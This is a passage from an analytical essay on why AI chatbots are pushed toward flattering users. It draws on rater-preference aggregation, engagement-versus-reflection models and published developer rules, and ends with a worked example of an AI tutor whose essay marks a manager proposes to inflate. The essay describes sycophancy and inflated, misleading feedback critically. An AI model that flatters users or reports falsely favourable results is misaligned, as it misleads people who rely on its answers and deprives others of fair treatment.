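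Suppose flattering advice also leads some people into expensive mistakes, and an extra 2% of subscribers notice and leave each month. Cancellations rise to 7%, and the average subscriber pays only $286 before canceling. With these invented numbers, flattery pays as long as fewer than 1% of subscribers a month leave because of its mistakes.

Users enjoy praise on the first day, but a bad business plan may take a year to fail. A company that compares a flattering version of its AI with a franker one for a month will see most of the benefit of flattery and little of the harm. In October 2025, OpenAI set a year-end target for daily users, which left less than three months for the effects of bad advice to appear.

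A company's incentives also depend on how it makes money. If users pay a flat monthly fee, longer conversations use more computing power without earning more, so the company has a reason to solve people's problems quickly, provided they renew. If advertising funds the service, longer conversations can mean more advertisements, and a chatbot that people enjoy talking to is worth more to the company even when it is no more useful.

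The person who pays for an AI system may also not be the one who uses it. An employer that buys a coding assistant for 200 programmers can count the faults that reach its customers and gains nothing when the assistant flatters them, so it has a reason to pay for accuracy. But many employers will decide whether to renew by asking the programmers if they like the tool, which again gives the vendor a reason to please users.

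Individuals will pay for bad news too, if a mistake would cost them enough. A house buyer hires a surveyor to find problems such as damp. If one house in ten has a hidden fault that costs £20,000 to repair, a surveyor who always finds it saves buyers an average of £2,000 compared with one who tells every buyer the house is sound. A missed fault also tends to show eventually, so the surveyor who reassures everyone risks his reputation.

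A company could sell a candid chatbot on the same terms for tax returns, contracts or code. It would have more trouble selling one that advises on quarrels with friends, because few customers would learn that the unwelcome advice had been better.

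## Arguments for holding to a standard and for following users

Even if flattery sells better than candour, that doesn't settle which a company should sell. Selling people what they like isn't always wrong, as when a café sells cake. People who argue about chatbots often disagree about whose judgment should count: the user's stated judgment, the user's judgment after reflection, or the judgment of someone who knows how to do the chatbot's job well.

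### Giving users what they choose

Economists have traditionally inferred what people want from what they choose. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the corresponding view of AI, that a system serves someone well by satisfying her preferences, "preferentist". They reject this view but cite prominent researchers, including Stuart Russell, who treat preferences as the target.

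One argument for following users is that they know why they are asking and the company doesn't. If a user wants two lines and the company gives him six paragraphs because it thinks thoroughness is good for him, it is overriding his wishes for his own benefit, which is paternalism. OpenAI makes the related argument that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

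This is a good argument for respecting people's aims, but their ratings don't always reflect those aims. Suppose a woman asks whether the last bus runs on Sundays and adds that she hopes so. She will like "yes" better than "no", but she is asking because she wants to get home. A false "yes" would defeat that purpose, so it isn't paternalistic for a chatbot to tell her the truth.

Following many users at once is harder. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, a decision-maker's ranking of outcomes must be a weighted sum of everyone's preferences:

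U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here U₁ measures how much the first person values an outcome, and w₁ is the weight that person gets. The conditions are that everyone, including the decision-maker, follows the standard axioms of rational choice, and that the decision-maker prefers whatever everybody prefers. People must also have the same beliefs about the facts, which they don't when they disagree about whether an answer is correct.

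AI companies don't measure these values anyway. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that training on many raters' choices between replies amounts to a *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Suppose 60 people rank a candid reply first, a flattering one second and a rambling one third, while another 40 rank the flattering reply first, the rambling one second and the candid one third. The flattering reply wins by 140 points to 120, even though 60 of the 100 people prefer the candid one.

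- Candid: 60 × 2 = 120 points
- Flattering: 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140 points
- Rambling: 40 × 1 = 40 points

The flattering reply wins, although 60% of people prefer the candid reply to it. If the company had left out the rambling reply, the candid one would have won 60 to 40. So the reply that users appear to prefer can depend on which bad replies the company included in the comparison.

Users may also want something that harms someone else. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a model that can produce copyrighted short stories. They are sincere and probably right that they would enjoy it, but nobody has asked the writers of those stories.

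### What users would choose on reflection

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only how much they use it. In their model, people sometimes act on impulse and sometimes on a considered view of whether their time is well spent.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. A user judges, on reflection, that a chatbot's first answer is worth 10 points to her and that each further exchange subtracts 1 point for lost time. She would stop if she thought about it, but each reply ends in a teaser, and each time there is some chance that she carries on without thinking.

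| Chance of carrying on each time | Average exchanges per visit | Value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 9 |
| 80% | 5 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 95% | 20 | −9 |

In the last row, she would be better off never opening the chatbot, and she quits once she realises this. Until then, each change that made the replies harder to leave looked like an improvement in the company's figures. In the full model of Kleinberg and colleagues, usage can also climb steadily before people suddenly give up the platform.

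Longer visits can also be a good sign. If each further exchange added 1 point for her instead of subtracting 1, ten exchanges would be worth 19 points. The usage log would record ten exchanges in both cases.

On this view, a deployer should serve the user's considered preferences. This approach avoids the charge of paternalism because the aims are still the user's own. The deployer can learn something about those preferences by asking users a month later whether their time was well spent, or by letting them set limits in advance.

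The approach works best when people would change their minds only because they learned more facts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's values also change in other ways, for example when someone adopts a new way of life. That person is no better informed after the change than before, so there is no single answer to what they would want on reflection. Preferences can also adapt to bad circumstances. Some of the people who grieved for GPT-4o might have endorsed their attachment after any amount of reflection, but that alone wouldn't show it was good for them.

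A company can also easily pass off its own opinion as its customers' better judgment, because nobody can observe what a person would want under ideal conditions. It is much safer to rely on what users say afterwards than on a theory about what they would say.

### What the system's role requires

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should meet the standards of its social role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road even if its passenger is in a hurry, and an assistant should behave as a good assistant would.

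On this view, preferences still matter, but as evidence. When a company asks raters whether a reply is truthful, the raters judge it against a standard, and their answers help the model learn that standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think much of current training already works this way, although companies describe it as learning what people prefer. If the researchers are right, the question raters are asked matters a great deal, because "Was this accurate?" and "Did you like this?" can produce different models, and a thumbs-up button doesn't specify either question.

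They also accept ordinary preference-following for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people can weigh price against quality fairly easily. A general assistant needs to do more than follow preferences. It shouldn't assume it knows what a user wants. If she is choosing between two careers that are hard to compare, it should help her understand them and leave the choice to her. It should put her deeper values ahead of a passing request. It should also respect other people, so it might try to talk an angry user out of hurting someone.

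This view explains more than the other two. A referee who made decisions to please the players would be failing as a referee, even if the players were happy on reflection. But the role of a general chatbot is vague. The same man may use it as both an accountant and a confidant. A good accountant corrects him, while a good confidant may just listen for a while, and a question about his divorce could belong to either role.

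### Who sets the standard, and by what right?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to list every standard for an assistant, and think society will have to decide what the standards are. Until then, the deployer decides, although knowing how to build a system doesn't give anyone the right to decide how it should treat people. The deployer can also define the assistant's role to suit itself. An employer could say that a good workplace assistant never mentions trade unions, and ICE could have said that its tool's role was to carry out the government's priorities.

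One response is to publish the rules. OpenAI argues that published rules constrain a company because it has to change them openly. That is an advantage over quiet retuning, though publication does not ensure that the rules are good.

A second reply is to consult the people affected. OpenAI has changed its Model Spec in response to public criticism, although its staff approve the final text. It is hard to decide whose views should count. If most raters don't notice a particular kind of insult, a majority vote will teach the model that the insult is harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing raters from the people most exposed to the harm and, in some serious disagreements, giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. This protects minorities, but it could let one unreasonable person block a sensible rule.

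Full agreement is rare, so they also propose using rules that people would agree to if they negotiated. This is faster than a real negotiation, but someone has to imagine the outcome, and if the deployer does so, the original objection still applies. For cases with little effect on outsiders, they make a better suggestion: people who disagree can each have a system that works their way. For example, people don't need a national agreement on whether chatbots should make jokes.

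The third reply is to let people appeal. A person who can contest both a decision and the rule behind it doesn't have to accept the deployer's authority on trust. A feedback form is weaker because the deployer can read it and do nothing.

These replies don't make a company's authority democratic, and they are weakest where people can't switch to another company. But the objection also applies to following users, because a deployer that trains on ratings still decides whom to ask, what to ask them and how much each answer counts. Those decisions also set a standard, which outsiders will find harder to dispute because nobody has written it down.

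### What three developers have written

The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates hard rules, which users can't switch off, from defaults, which they can. The hard rules mostly concern serious harm, while avoiding sycophancy is a default. The facts in an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question, and a model asked for criticism should give some instead of praise. A user can presumably still ask outright for uncritical encouragement, but ChatGPT shouldn't give it merely because the user seems to want it. OpenAI also promises not to optimise replies for revenue, or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

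Anthropic's rule on honesty is stricter. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should basically never lie, even with white lies. The rule covers only sincere statements, so Claude may still play a character or argue one side of a debate. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, compares this exception to bluffing in a board game where everyone has agreed to it. The constitution's position on wellbeing is close to the considered-preference view, since it accepts reliance on Claude that the person would endorse on reflection. Askell says in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that telling people something hard to hear can be a way of caring for them, if it isn't harsh.

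Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own MAI models on 14 September 2026. The code doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, explains that the code takes priority over the policies of the organisation deploying the model, which take priority over the user's preferences. A model should fail at a task rather than seriously violate the code. Hennis's account is mostly about human control, such as never resisting shutdown, and doesn't mention flattery.

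| Developer | What users can change | What they can't change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tone, depth, format and point of view, including asking for insults; truthfulness and objectivity only by explicit instruction | The hard rules |
| Anthropic | Bluntness, crude language, role-play | Claude's honesty in sincere statements |
| Microsoft (draft) | Whatever the code and the deploying organisation's policy leave open | The code, or that organisation's policy |

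Under the ranking in Microsoft's draft, if a bank deploys an MAI model with a formal manner, a customer who wants a chatty one may not get it. Anthropic also lets businesses that build on Claude give it another name and personality, within its honesty rules.

All three developers describe behaviour they are aiming for. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do. OpenAI's compliance scores come from its own test, which uses a few examples to cover as many rules as possible, so they are weak evidence about any single rule, such as the one on sycophancy. Anthropic promises to report where Claude departs from the constitution, but this relies on Anthropic to find and disclose the departures. Microsoft hasn't yet used its draft in training and plans a revised version to guide its models from 2027, so there is no compliance to measure yet.

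Outside checks exist but are limited. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against the developers' published rules and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. Its judges were AI models, including the developers' own, and may share the blind spots of the models they judge. To test more directly whether a model's manner affects the substance of its answers, a developer could ask the same thousand factual questions with each tone and persona it offers and publish how often the answers differ.

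### When to hold firm and when to change

The best reason for a deployer to hold firm is that the system's output states a fact. People can agree to raise a speed limit from 50 to 60, but agreeing that a car was doing 49 doesn't make it true if the car was doing 58. A deployer can leave out a fact nobody needs, or explain it more kindly, but complaints aren't a reason to report a different one.

A deployer should also be slow to retune a system to please users who can't check its output, because their disapproval is weak evidence that the output is wrong. The output may still be wrong, so the deployer has to find someone who can check it.

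If a system's decisions harm other people, its users' approval isn't enough, however well informed. The officers who used ICE's tool could be satisfied with a recommendation that wrongly kept a man in detention.

The last reason to keep to the standard is that the user would later object to the retuning. A deployer can test this by imagining telling her in a year exactly what it did and why. If it would be embarrassed to explain, it shouldn't make the change. A better test is to ask people who used the system a year ago.

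The best reason to change a standard is that it was a poor proxy for its purpose. The cook who objected about cured salmon was defending the food-safety rule's purpose against its wording. Users often notice such faults first because they see cases that nobody considered when writing the rule. To confirm a fault, the deployer needs to show that following the rule defeats its purpose in those cases, which a large number of complaints doesn't show.

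In matters of taste, such as the order of songs in a shuffle, the deployer should usually give people what they like. A choice counts as taste only if no factual claim depends on it and it leaves no one else worse off.

The deployer can also change a rule when the people it affects openly agree to a new one. They may be a much larger group than the users, and "openly" means people can see the new rule in operation. The Premier League's clubs agreed to thicker offside lines, but the league then showed viewers pictures that hid the tolerance.

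These reasons can conflict. If a number is accurate but the wrong basis for a decision, the deployer should keep the number and change the decision it leads to. Open agreement can make up for a burden on others if they are among those who agree, but it can't make a false statement true. Many conflicts are smaller than they look, because users have rejected a whole package and the deployer can change one part of it.

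### A tutor that gives low marks

Suppose a company sells an AI tutor that marks 16-year-olds' practice history essays out of 20, using the exam board's published scheme. The pass mark is 10, and Nadia's essay gets 8. Three experienced examiners who haven't seen that mark give the essay 7, 8 and 9, and the tutor matches examiners' marks about as closely on several hundred other essays. Students with marks below 10 give the tutor an average of 2 stars out of 5, while those with marks above 14 give it 4.5. A manager proposes adding 3 marks to every essay below 12, which would put an essay marked 11 ahead of one marked 13.

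The mark should stay at 8. It is a claim about what an examiner would award, and Nadia can't check it until the real exam, when she will suffer if it was wrong. Her school may also use the marks to decide who gets extra help, so inflating hers could deprive another student of a place.

The manager could reply that low marks make students give up. That is a serious objection, and the company should test it. Suppose students in Nadia's position have a 50% chance of passing if they revise harder, 30% if they carry on as before and 10% if they give up. The results for 100 of them might look like this:

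| What they see | Revise harder | Carry on | Give up | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mark, blunt comments | 50 | 30 | 20 | 36 |
| True mark, useful comments | 70 | 25 | 5 | 43 |
| Mark raised to 11 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 34 |

With these invented numbers, the false mark would lead to more passes than the blunt comments if those comments made more than 30 students give up and 50 still revised harder. Useful comments would still do better than either. The company could also let Nadia read the comments first and see the mark later. If she asked not to see the mark at all, the company could leave it out without telling her anything false.

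The company should follow its students' preferences on how feedback is worded. "Weak argument" could become "You describe three causes of the war but don't say which mattered most. Doing that could earn you two or three more marks." Nadia can choose a blunt or gentle tone, and star ratings are a reasonable way to find out which she likes. But "Great essay!" above a mark of 8 is a false statement too, so the company shouldn't adopt such praise because it gets higher ratings.

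Making the tutor friendlier may also make its marking more generous. Researchers found that some models became less accurate when trained to be warmer. The company can guard against this by using one program to set the mark and another to write the comments. The company can also re-mark the same 500 essays after each change of tone. If the average rises from 11.0 to 11.6, the change has affected the marks as well as the tone.

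Nadia should be able to appeal a mark by pointing to a passage and saying which criterion she thinks the tutor misapplied. A teacher then marks the essay without seeing the first mark, and the new mark replaces the old one if the teacher finds a mistake.

Appeals will correct errors in only one direction, though. Suppose that in every 100 essays, the tutor marks ten too low by 2 points and ten too high by 2 points. If every student whose mark is too low appeals and nobody else does, the teachers will correct the ten low marks and leave the ten high ones. The average mark will then be 0.2 points too high. So the teachers should also mark a random sample of the essays that nobody has appealed.

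The exam board's marking scheme gives 4 of the 20 marks for spelling. Nadia got 7 out of 16 for history and 1 out of 4 for spelling. Students with dyslexia complain that the scheme penalizes them for something that isn't history. They may be right. If the grade is meant to measure historical understanding, spelling is a poor proxy for it.

The tutoring company still shouldn't drop the spelling marks on its own, because its marks would no longer predict exam results. It can show the two parts separately and send the complaints to the board. The board should hear from students, teachers, and the colleges and employers who rely on the grades, since some of them may be using a history grade as evidence that someone can write clearly. If the board decides to change the scheme, it should announce the year the new one begins, so that nobody unknowingly compares marks from different schemes.

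Without the spelling marks, Nadia scored 7 out of 16, which is equivalent to just under 9 out of 20. She would still have failed, so even a justified complaint about the marking scheme wouldn't have been a reason to pass her.
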